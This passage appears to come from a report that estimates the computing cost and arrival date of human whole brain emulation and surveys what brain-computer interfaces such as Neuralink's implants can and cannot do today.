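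Most of those updates are unnecessary, because cortical neurons fire only a few times a second and at nearly every step no pulse reaches a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a pulse arrives, calculating all the decay since the last pulse at once. At one pulse per second, each synapse takes about 100 operations per second instead of 80,000. The table compares the number of H100s that each approach needs. The event-driven column also accounts for long-term plasticity, which doubles the memory per synapse, and for storing many of the numbers at half precision, which offsets some of that increase.

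| Task | Update every synapse at every step | Event-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | About 5,000 |
| Holding the network in memory | 34,000 | About 40,000 |
| Moving data in and out of memory | 9 million | 12,000–36,000 |

The memo concludes that memory capacity becomes the only binding limit, which looks a little optimistic. The bottom right entry rests on the memo's assumptions of one pulse per synapse per second, 64 bytes moved per pulse, and memory working at 10% to 30% of its full speed because the reads are scattered. At three pulses per second, which the memo treats as the more conservative average, moving the data could take more chips than storing it. Zanichelli and colleagues add that event-driven programs lose much of their advantage when many neurons fire at once, and that few tools for running brain models on AI chips support such programs yet.

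Faster processors will not help much. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019), a performance study of brain-tissue models, found that as the network grows, memory speed and delays between chips become severe bottlenecks for every type of neuron model. Peak processing speed has tripled roughly every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

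### The Fudan simulation

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest practical test, a Fudan University model with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that also runs most AI). One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 times, and 118.8 seconds at 30. The speed usually quoted, 1/120 of real time, is the slowest of the three. In 2021 a Japanese team ran a cerebellum model with 68 billion neurons and far fewer synapses at 1/578 of real time, on a supercomputer with 82,944 nodes.

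Lu and colleagues attribute the slowness to memory access and the volume of pulses passing between chips. They had already cut the heaviest of this traffic by up to half by choosing more carefully which neurons shared a chip. Schons likewise says the processors spent their time waiting for data from neighbouring processors. But a fourfold rise in firing less than doubled the running time, so much of the delay must have come from work the chips had to do at every step, however few pulses there were.

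A real emulation would put more load on the hardware than the Fudan simulation did. That simulation used the simplest kind of neuron, with less than a third of the synapses the memo assumes, and left out signal delays and learning. Its time step was one millisecond, ten times longer than in the estimates above. But each chip had only 16 gigabytes of memory, a fifth of an H100's, so newer machines could run faster than 1/120 of real time. The experiment shows that a network with this many neurons can run, and that the links between chips are a serious problem.

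### Chips, dollars and copies

The LessWrong memo puts one real-time emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. The top of the range comes from dividing 3.5 petabytes of network state by 80 gigabytes per chip, which gives about 44,000. The central estimate of 20,000 depends on being able to shrink the state to about 2 petabytes by deleting the weakest connections, and the low estimate of 10,000 depends on deleting more. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves properly after such deletions, so 40,000 is the safer number to plan with. Keeping the plasticity data at full precision would raise the total to about 56,000.

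Schons also estimates 20,000 GPUs for a human model, but he led the 2025 report that supplied the memo's data, so his estimate doesn't independently confirm the memo's. Andregg (2023), in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, suggests that running an emulation may be easier than people assume if a circuit-level model is enough, though he too calls connectivity a significant challenge.

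At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the central estimate gives a running cost of

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour,

or about $350 million for a year without breaks. The full range is $20,000 to $80,000 per hour, far above what almost any human worker earns. An owner of the chips would avoid the cloud provider's margin, but that would not change the picture.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 and used in the memo, forecasts that the world will have AI hardware equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that is enough for 2,000 emulations, or 1,000 to 4,000 across the memo's range. One percent of the hardware would run about 20. The same scenario forecasts 100 million H100-equivalents a year later, enough for 5,000 emulations. Any hardware overhang in the next few years would therefore be small, unless someone finds a model that needs much less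 hardware.

These counts also assume that the chips are close together. Light in an optical fibre travels about 20 kilometres in a tenth of a millisecond, so chips that have to exchange data at every step must be on the same site. The supercomputer El Capitan, with 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, could hold one or two emulations, but a hundred thousand chips scattered across ten countries might not be able to run any.

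### How fast an emulation could run

The time step also limits speed. An emulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds must finish each step within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) to keep pace with a living brain. To run N times faster, it must finish each step within 100/N microseconds.

With 20,000 chips, each holds about 4.3 million neurons, and updating a five-compartment neuron takes about 345 operations. At half precision, an H100 gets through 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second, so the neurons alone take

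4.3 × 10^6 × 345 ÷ (1.3 × 10^14) ≈ 11 microseconds per step.

At five times human speed, the time budget is 20 microseconds. The neurons take 11, which leaves 9 for synapses and messages between chips. At ten times human speed, the budget is 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neurons alone. The memo's ceiling of about five times human speed follows from these limits.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a typical emulation to run much faster, at 1,000 times human speed. He assumes a mature emulation economy with cheap, highly parallel hardware, where the cost of running a mind rises only in proportion to its speed. Today's chips meet that condition better than the memo's ceiling suggests, at least for arithmetic. Spreading the neurons over 2.3 million H100s would cut the update time to the 0.1 microseconds that a thousandfold speed-up requires. The total bill would be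 enormous, but each hour of thought would cost under $5,000, compared with $8,000 on the 20,000-chip machine running at five times human speed.

Communication delays rule out reaching Hanson's figure with 2.3 million H100s. A single round trip across a data-centre network takes about a microsecond, ten times as long as the 0.1 microseconds available for each step. Even with perfect switches, light in a fibre travels only 20 metres in that time, and no one can fit that many H100s and their cooling into a space that small. Hanson's figure needs machines that fit a whole brain model into a room or less, with memory right beside the processing circuits. Neuromorphic computers are an early move in that direction. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, so matching a human brain would take about 75 of them by neuron count but 1,300 by synapse count.

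The five-times limit could be raised somewhat. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take milliseconds to arrive, so the chips that model those parts could exchange pulses in batches instead of at every step. A simpler neuron model would shorten the 11 microseconds. Either change might allow 10 or 20 times human speed on hardware like today's, but 1,000 times would need a different kind of computer.

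Running an emulation slowly saves few chips, because they have to hold the network in fast memory at any speed. An emulation at half speed needs nearly as many chips as one at full speed, so each hour of thought costs nearly twice as much. If the emulation is stopped, its owner can move the file to ordinary storage and free the chips.

### Whether a cheaper model could replace the costly one

Engineers often shrink a large AI model by training a smaller one to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. This might also work on an emulation. Engineers would run the expensive emulation for a while and train a neural network to predict what it does.

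*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the usual reference for how far costs might fall, investigates how much computing would be enough to match the brain's abilities. Carlsmith's best guess for one particular type of brain model is about 10^15 operations per second, which is 14,000 times less than the detailed scenario and several hundred times less than the event-driven version. Fifteen H100s could do that much general-purpose arithmetic for $30 an hour. A distilled network might also use the fast matrix circuits that a biological model can't, in which case a single chip could be enough.

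Carlsmith does not present 10^15 as the brain's true equivalent, and he warns that memory and memory speed are further constraints. These look severe here, since fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory, or one bit for every 18 synapses. A distilled model that small would have to discard nearly everything specific about the original brain's wiring. It might keep a lawyer's professional skills, since AI models already fit a lot of expertise into a few terabytes or less, but whether it could keep the lawyer's memories is much less clear.

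The training data matters just as much. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could record every pulse entering and leaving each region, which would quickly give them plenty of data to train a replacement for it. The result would still count as an emulation, at the level of regions rather than neurons. If engineers can use only what the person says and does, they get far less information per hour, and the result is closer to the diary model from the first section.

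The LessWrong memo's guess is that a distilled model could learn the next few seconds of someone's behaviour fairly cheaply, but probably not how the person's beliefs and habits develop over months or years. Many copies can generate short recordings in parallel, but a year of one mind's development has to run in sequence. On 20,000 chips at five times human speed, that year would take ten weeks and cost about $70 million. It would also put what may be a conscious person through a year of life to produce training data. Engineers would then need more long runs of the original to check whether the distilled model still behaves like it.

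## When emulation might arrive: the forecasts and what drives them

Forecasts for the first human emulation run from the late 2040s to about 2125. Most forecasters expect AGI to come first, and an AGI might need only a few years for work forecast to take decades. The time it could save depends on how much of the work is thinking, which AI can speed up, and how much is chemistry, microscopy and waiting for cells to grow.

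### Where the 2064 estimate comes from

People often quote 2064 as the expected date. It comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), by Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. A Monte Carlo model runs many times with randomly drawn inputs, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

Each of Sandberg's runs begins with a random choice of how detailed the emulation has to be. The choice centres on detailed electrophysiology, meaning the electrical behaviour of the parts of each neuron. The level of detail determines C, the operations per second that the emulation needs. Sandberg then draws a hardware budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, on a logarithmic scale, so a budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion. For M(t), the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, he fits an S-shaped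 curve to a random resample of historical data, so progress eventually levels off. The hardware is ready in the first year when

M(t) × B ≥ C.

Scanning and neuroscience get simpler treatment. Serious research begins at some point in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning then takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10. The time needed to learn how to turn scans into working models is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years. The emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

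T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

Sandberg generated 100,000 runs. Among those that produced an emulation, a quarter did so before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. The chance of an emulation before 2040 was 2.4%. But in 20% of all runs the hardware never became good enough, so only 40% of all runs had produced an emulation by 2064. Counting every run, the median falls between 2064 and 2080, probably in the early 2070s.

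The result depends heavily on the choice of data and curve. With an older set of computing prices, the median for successful runs shifts to 2059, but 51% of runs never succeed, so the median over all runs is "never". With a plain exponential curve, which follows the slow long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000, the median is 2115. Sandberg calls the inputs his guesses and recommends taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt".

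Some of those guesses are also out of date. Hardware arrived last in 56% of his runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But renting the hardware for one emulation already fits within his budget range, at the previous section's estimate of $350 million a year, if five-compartment neurons are detailed enough. The date would then depend on scanning and neuroscience, the parts he modelled most crudely. He expected serious work on scanning a whole human brain to begin within a 30-year period, of which 12 years have passed. If nobody has begun yet, a rerun would have to exclude start dates in those 12 years. The model also omits simulating a body and an environment for the emulation to live in, which *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) counts as essential.

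Whether hardware, scanning or neuroscience comes last affects how abrupt the change would be. If hardware comes last, researchers will have working models of smaller animals well beforehand, and the first human emulations will be scarce. If neuroscience comes last, computers may have been powerful enough for years (a "hardware overhang"), and a breakthrough could produce many emulations at once in a field that most people had stopped watching. Among Sandberg's runs in which scanning or neuroscience came last, a million dollars bought at least several billion emulations in a quarter of cases and at least 10^16 in a tenth, although he doesn't know how plausible such runs are.

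### Newer forecasts

Schons forecasts the date and cost of emulation in stages. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval fish within three to eight years (2029 to 2034) if someone invests about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and one of a generic human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would mean the late 2060s to the late 2090s. Since he lists only possible delays, the late 2040s is closer to his earliest plausible date than to a median.

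His forecast also requires far more money than the field now receives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the LessWrong memo from the previous section, estimates that annual funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars. At $20 million a year, raising $20 billion for a human emulation would take a thousand years.

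According to the memo, Schons's human emulation would probably be frozen, unable to form lasting memories. This may be unfair, because Schons lists plasticity among his minimum requirements. But his dates are for a generic brain. He calls transferring a particular person's identity another step "up the speculation ladder" and gives no date for it.

Neuroscientists outside the field are more pessimistic. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. The median respondent expected an emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. The typical respondent therefore expects a worm with 300 neurons to take longer than Schons expects a fly with 140,000 to take. Different standards for success could explain part of the gap. Only 33 respondents came from the group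 specializing in how brains store memories, and the other 279 had presented at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

By October 2025, 173 people had contributed to *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Their combined estimate was November 2073, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. Hanson expects emulations within about a century.

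For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a digital mind of any kind, not only an emulation, would exist by 2050. When respondents divided 100% among the possible kinds of first digital mind, the medians were 50% for a machine learning system, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for something else and 20% for no digital mind ever existing. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably over-sampled people who think digital minds are likely or important.

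| Forecast | First human emulation | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Schons | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Expert conversations and technology trends, 2026 |
| Sandberg | Median 2064, if it ever arrives | 100,000 random scenarios, 2014 |
| Metaculus | November 2073 | 173 forecasters, October 2025 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | About 2125 | Survey of 312 neuroscientists, 2024 |

### Why most forecasters expect AGI first

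In October 2025, the 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Forecasters on another Metaculus question gave the same chance that mind uploading would come before AGI. Forecast dates also put AGI first. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. They also report that the most recent large survey of AI researchers has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The Metaculus estimate for emulation is 26 years later than that.

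AI companies can already sell what they build, and investors give them hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Emulation researchers have no product to sell and have not yet emulated even a worm. AI developers also have more ways to succeed, because any system that does the work will count as AGI, whereas an emulation has to match the brain's particular design, which nobody fully understands.

The 15% that Caviola and Saad's respondents gave to brain simulations isn't directly comparable to the 1%, because their question was about the first *conscious* system. Someone who thinks that AGI will arrive by 2035 and that language models can never have experiences could reasonably expect an emulation to be the first digital mind. The median respondent gave an 88% chance that brain simulations could be conscious in principle, and a 70% chance that machine learning systems could be.

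For emulation to come first, AI progress would probably have to stall, or governments would have to stop it. The memo gives a guess of about 10% that a global moratorium would be politically possible in a world where emulations would be useful. But a moratorium strict enough to prevent AGI would also prevent AGI from helping with emulation. Emulation would then follow Schons's schedule, so the moratorium would have to last for decades.

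A sudden increase in funding would probably not change the order either. A billion dollars is 10 to 50 times what the field receives each year, but hiring and training people and building laboratories take years. According to the memo, such an investment would probably have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

### How much an AGI could shorten the work

AI already traces neurons through images, and a more capable system could make proofreading essentially free. It could also design better experiments and find faster ways to simulate molecules. The memo's author assumes that a superintelligent AI does all of this, and asks how long the physical steps would still take:

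| Step | Time | Why it takes that long |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
| Test the method on mice | 2–4 months | Researchers have to scan at least one mouse, run the emulation, compare its behaviour and fix what went wrong |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Fixing, expanding and staining the tissue takes several weeks, even with unlimited equipment |

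The steps mostly have to happen in order, and the times in the table add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's own total is about six months at best, if some steps overlap, and could easily be more than twelve. The best case also assumes that every step works the first time and that someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. Elsewhere, the memo's estimate is "several years after AGI". The longer estimate seems safer, because the first AGI may be only about as capable as a human expert, while the six-month schedule requires a superintelligence with factories.

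The first step, learning how neurons change over hours and days, is the most uncertain. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then destroy them to measure their molecules. Each measurement would show what happened to one neuron over one period. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation requires. An AI could try to simulate the molecules instead, but with current methods each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

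The rules would also have to be very accurate. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble the original person on a long course of some drug. Testing for this takes time that even a superintelligence can't skip. Engineers could run an emulated mouse at five times normal speed, but they would still have to wait a month to see what the living mouse remembers after a month.

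The memo argues that a superintelligence probably couldn't find a much faster way to scan, because any method has to extract petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres across, and no known signal can carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. The memo also acknowledges that its search for alternatives was not thorough. This is a weak point in the estimate, since a superintelligence would be expected to find methods that people have missed.

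Schons expects AI to help enormously with some tasks but doubts that the gains would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue work can go, specialised equipment is expensive, and research on human brain tissue raises ethical problems. Much of the skill comes from years of practice at the bench. A discovery could also make the task harder, for instance by showing that an accurate model needs labels for hundreds of molecules instead of a few.

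A simple formula shows how far apart he and the memo's author are. Suppose the project would take T₀ years without AGI, AI cannot speed up a share s of that time, and it does the rest a times faster. The project then takes

T = T₀ × (s + (1 − s)/a).

Schons's late 2040s date is about 22 years away. If a quarter of that time could not be shortened and AI did everything else 100 times faster, the project would take 5.7 years. Finishing in one year would require that share to be below 5%, however fast the AI was. Some of Schons's obstacles might shrink after AGI, since a very rich AI-driven economy could buy thousands of microscopes and train robots to do the bench work. But cells would still take time to grow, and memory would still have to be tested over long periods. If someone makes emulation a priority, a lag of several years after AGI looks more likely than one of several months.

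Forecasters seem to doubt that human mind uploading will happen within five years of AGI. On the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, 49 people gave a combined probability of 1.5% in December 2024, with a range from 0.1% to 30%. Uploading is harder than generic emulation, and some forecasters may have had a fairly weak AGI in mind. But an AGI owner would already have cheap intellectual labour, and so would have little commercial reason to spend billions on copying brains. People who hope to live longer might pay for the work instead.

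Combining AGI forecasts with these lags gives much earlier dates than the human forecasts in the table above. The scenario *AI 2027* has AGI arriving in 2027, so the memo's shortest schedule would put the first emulation in about 2028, and a lag of several years would put it in the early 2030s. The memo uses that scenario only for its computing forecasts. It forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, which implies an emulation in the 2030s or early 2040s if someone pursues it. Each of these dates adds an uncertain lag to an uncertain AGI date, and none of the sources above gives them as a median forecast.

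### The case that uploading will never work

Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026), an essay based on a talk at the Medical University of Vienna, puts the probability that uploading will ever happen and make people immortal at "basically zero". The essay accepts that engineers may overcome the technical problems. Its deeper objection is that believers in uploading commit what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, which is to mistake a description for the thing it describes. A connectome with equations attached is a description of a brain. Running the equations makes that description change over time, just as running a weather model does, but the weather model doesn't produce rain. If minds are something that living bodies do, as the essay's subtitle claims, then a better scan would only produce a more accurate description of the brain.

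Functionalists reply that although simulated rain isn't wet, some simulated things do what the originals do. A simulated calculator, for example, really does add. On their view, a pain or a belief is defined by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, so a system that reproduces all those roles has a mind. The philosopher David Chalmers supports this with a thought experiment much like Moravec's gradual replacement surgery. If every artificial part sends exactly the same signals as the neuron it replaces, the person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their experiences. Anyone who thinks the final system has no mind must explain when the mind disappeared and why the person kept insisting that nothing had happened.

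The thought experiment assumes that artificial parts could reproduce everything relevant about a neuron. A critic who thinks minds depend on living tissue will reject that assumption. Philosophers are divided. Functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view in a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, but only 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards it.

Even if the essay is right that nobody will ever survive as an upload, a machine that behaves like a human brain could still arrive in 2064 and do a lawyer's job, so the argument has little bearing on dated forecasts. The possible obstacles to such a machine are empirical. The brain might have no level of detail below which the rest can be ignored, or it might store essential information in activity that stops at death. Sandberg left such obstacles out of his model because he saw no way to estimate their probability.

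In a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median neuroscientist gave about a 40% chance that the structure of a well-preserved brain contains enough information for an emulation. Across all of Sandberg's runs, the chance of an emulation by 2064 was also 40%. Accepting the neuroscientists' figure would lower that to 16% (40% of 40%), at least for methods that scan dead brains. Respondents disagreed sharply on whether a well-preserved brain would retain at least some readable long-term memories. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few were close to the median of 41%.

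### What happened to Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Earlier predictions have a poor record. Merkle thought in 1989 that a full map of the human brain's connections was a few decades away, but nobody has yet completed one even for a mouse brain. Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. His project got as far as simulating part of a rat's cortex and ended in 2024, according to Prosthetic Gods' *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, the notes to a podcast episode.

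The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023. Sandberg listed it in 2014 among the signs that relevant work was already under way. A respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey cited part of it as one of many projects that "ultimately failed to deliver on their ambitious goals", and other respondents thought such failures had made funding harder to get. This is a direct problem for Schons's forecast, which depends on investors committing about $100 million before a fly emulation works and tens of billions before a human one does.

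The failures are weaker evidence about whether Schons's plan would work if someone paid for it. Blue Brain had to guess most of its wiring because no connectome existed, and a faster computer could not have fixed that. Schons wants to collect the wiring and activity recordings first, starting with animals small enough to measure almost completely. But the earlier projects struggled with the step from a map to a working brain, and that step is still the least developed part of his plan. A convincing emulation of a fly or fish by 2034 would be the first good evidence that researchers can take it. If they have the maps and recordings by then but no working emulation, the late 2040s will look far too early for a human one, unless AGI has sped up the work.

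## Human-machine hybrids: what brain-computer interfaces can do and how far they could go

A human-machine hybrid uses the living brain, so engineers can skip the hardest steps of emulation, such as mapping the brain's connections and working out the rules by which they change. They only have to record enough brain signals to work out what a person intends and, for some purposes, send signals back. Surgeons have put implants into dozens of people who had lost the use of their limbs or voice, and the best users can move a cursor about as well as a healthy person with a mouse. No one has shown that an implant can make a healthy person think or communicate faster.

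### How an implant reads an intention

When a neuron fires, it briefly changes the voltage in the fluid around it, and a nearby electrode can detect the change. The best-known implant is the N1 from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk co-founded in 2016. A surgical robot sews fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. They can sample only a tiny fraction of the neurons there, but neurons work in large groups with a lot of overlap. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* compares a brain region to a choir, where listening to 1% of the singers gives a good idea of the music.

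People who are paralysed can still try to move, and their motor cortex still responds. Software counts the pulses r_i that electrode i picks up in a short interval, often about a fiftieth of a second. One of the simplest decoders turns these counts into the cursor's speed in a given direction:

v = b + Σ_i w_i r_i

The participant tries to move the cursor towards known targets while the software adjusts the constant b and the weights w_i until v matches the intended movement. Newer decoders use a neural network instead of a sum, but they also learn from examples, so neither kind requires anyone to understand why a particular neuron fires.

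The same approach works for typing. In a trial by the US research consortium BrainGate, participants attempted finger movements, and an AI model picked the letters on a QWERTY keyboard that best matched those movements, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. A language model then tidied the text. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

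Speech decoders must also separate the words a user intends to say from those the user is reading silently, imagining or holding back (Jiang, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). Users of Neuralink's speech system previously pressed a physical button to start and stop decoding. Its engineers have now tested a version that detects the intention to speak from brain activity, but only with one participant (Chip.pl, *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować*, 2026).

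Decoders also tend to get worse as the signals change. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that models trained on 50,000 hours of its participants' recordings kept decoders working for weeks without recalibration. Its engineers moved a model from one participant to another, changed only 1% of its weights, and got better results than with the second person's existing decoder, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. If that works for more people, new users could start with a decoder that already mostly works.

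### Human trials at the end of 2026

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. At that point, US regulators allowed it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. Companies use pivotal trials to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that the company did not say how large or long the trial would be.

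Neuralink reports that its fastest cursor control reached 11.32 bits per second in October 2026, compared with 8 to 10 for healthy people using a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In the first patient, some of the implant's threads pulled back after surgery, and Musk later said that only 10% to 15% of the electrodes were working. Neuralink says that after it made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that its device has caused no serious adverse events, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

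University groups still have the best published results for speech. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded a woman's attempted speech at 62 words per minute, as Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes. A group at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words per minute that year with 253 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong when the vocabulary was large. A year later, a group at the University of California, Davis, cut the errors to about 3% with 256 electrodes, at roughly 32 words per minute. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute and presented its first speech data in October 2026.

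To compare these speeds with those of healthy people, the table uses five characters per word and one bit per character, the conversion in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). An English character carries so little information because the reader can often guess it from the preceding text.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
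| Neuralink, typing with imagined fingers | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| San Francisco speech implant | 78 | 6.5 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Narrator of a presentation | 160 | 13 |

Other companies have implanted fewer people. Synchron, a US company, avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Ten people had received one by 2025. Sixteen electrodes at that distance from the neurons can detect simple commands such as a click, but they can't support fast speech. Developers in China had implanted the Beinao-1, a 128-channel device that does not penetrate the brain, in three people by March 2025 and planned about ten more that year.

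In November 2025, Paradromics, a US company whose device has 421 electrodes, received permission for a small speech trial. It advertises a rate of more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. That rate is many times Neuralink's record, but the two are not comparable because Paradromics measures how much information its device collects, while Neuralink measures how fast a person can choose targets on a screen.

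### Restoring function and enhancing healthy people

For someone who cannot speak, 62 words per minute is an enormous improvement, but a healthy person would undergo brain surgery and end up communicating at half their typing speed. Only the cursor record exceeds the normal range, and the small gain would save an office worker very little time.

In an August 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk said that Neuralink would start by treating neurological damage but would try to give its patients faster communication than healthy people have. He would consider implants for healthy people once thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk. Neuralink added about one participant a month during most of 2026. LINK should speed this up, but Neuralink looks unlikely to have thousands of long-term users before the 2030s. Easier surgery would help, and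 in June 2026 the company first inserted threads without cutting open the dura, the tough membrane around the brain.

A participant in the speech trial recently used his implant to give orders to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl notes that Neuralink has not published speed or accuracy figures for the demonstration. Although this looks more like a merger with AI, the implant did the job of a keyboard, and Grok would have done the same work for anyone who typed the request. Someone who relied on Grok's reasoning all day might count as a hybrid, whether they used an implant or a phone.

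### Why writing is harder than reading

An electrode can also send signals into the brain. A small pulse of current changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby cells and makes them fire. The current affects any cell or passing axon that is close enough, so one electrode may set off many neurons that would not normally fire together.

More precise targeting would solve only part of the problem. Engineers can train a decoder by asking a participant to attempt a known movement and recording the brain activity that accompanies it. To write a memory, they would need to know which pattern of activity represents it in that person's brain, and no instruction to the participant would reveal that. According to the Stanford University review, direct control of neural functions remains beyond current scientific understanding. Crude stimulation can still be useful. Deep brain stimulation, for example,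 relieves tremor in Parkinson's disease without conveying information to the patient.

The retina is the easiest place to try more precise stimulation, because researchers can control the light it receives and model much of how it processes that light. In Stanford's artificial retina project, engineers first record the cells' spontaneous activity to identify their types, then test which cells each electrode activates. The device can then use a camera's images to choose pulses that make the cells send the brain a pattern of signals similar to the one a healthy retina would send.

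In 2024, Zheng and Meister harshly criticized earlier retinal implants, noting that all the patients were still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. Results have improved since. In a 2025 trial of PRIMA, a chip implanted under the retina of people with macular degeneration, sight improved meaningfully in 26 of the 32 participants tested after a year. They could read letters but did not regain normal vision. Musk hopes to bypass the eye with Blindsight, an implant that would stimulate the visual cortex.

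Transferring skills is a much more ambitious goal. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another person. The pianist tuned their own hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes through years of practice, and the copied pattern would have to suit the recipient's. Stimulation might help a learner improve faster by encouraging useful changes in the brain, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge. Uploading a pianist's whole brain would avoid the need to adapt the skill to someone else's brain, though the upload would need a body or instrument it could control.

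### The case for merging with AI

Musk argues that raising the bandwidth between brains and computers, the rate at which information passes between them, would keep people involved with AI. He said in 2024 that if an AI can communicate at terabits per second and a person at a few bits per second, talking to the person will be like "talking to a tree". He also thinks that people could give an AI a purpose. In his account, the limbic system supplies drives such as hunger and lust, the much cleverer cortex works to satisfy them, and computers already form a third layer that serves both.

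He expected links of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and said they might reach a megabit per second within five years, or by August 2029. The record in October 2026 was 11.32 bits per second, so it would have to rise about 88,000-fold in 34 months, doubling every two months.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a different argument in a 2017 blog post. He expected conflict if humans and AI both wanted to be the dominant species, and thought merging with AI was probably the best outcome. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger between 2025 and 2075. In January 2026 he and others launched Merge Labs with about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. The company wants to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, which might avoid the need for electrodes in the brain.

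Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has the most specific timetable. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect the cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold. Kurzweil wants the computers to work as extra layers of a person's own cortex, whereas Musk mainly wants a faster connection between a person and a separate AI.

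Current patients have far less than this. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, can use his implant to play chess by moving a cursor, but he has to work out the moves himself. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of him, nonetheless describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain".

### Would a faster link help?

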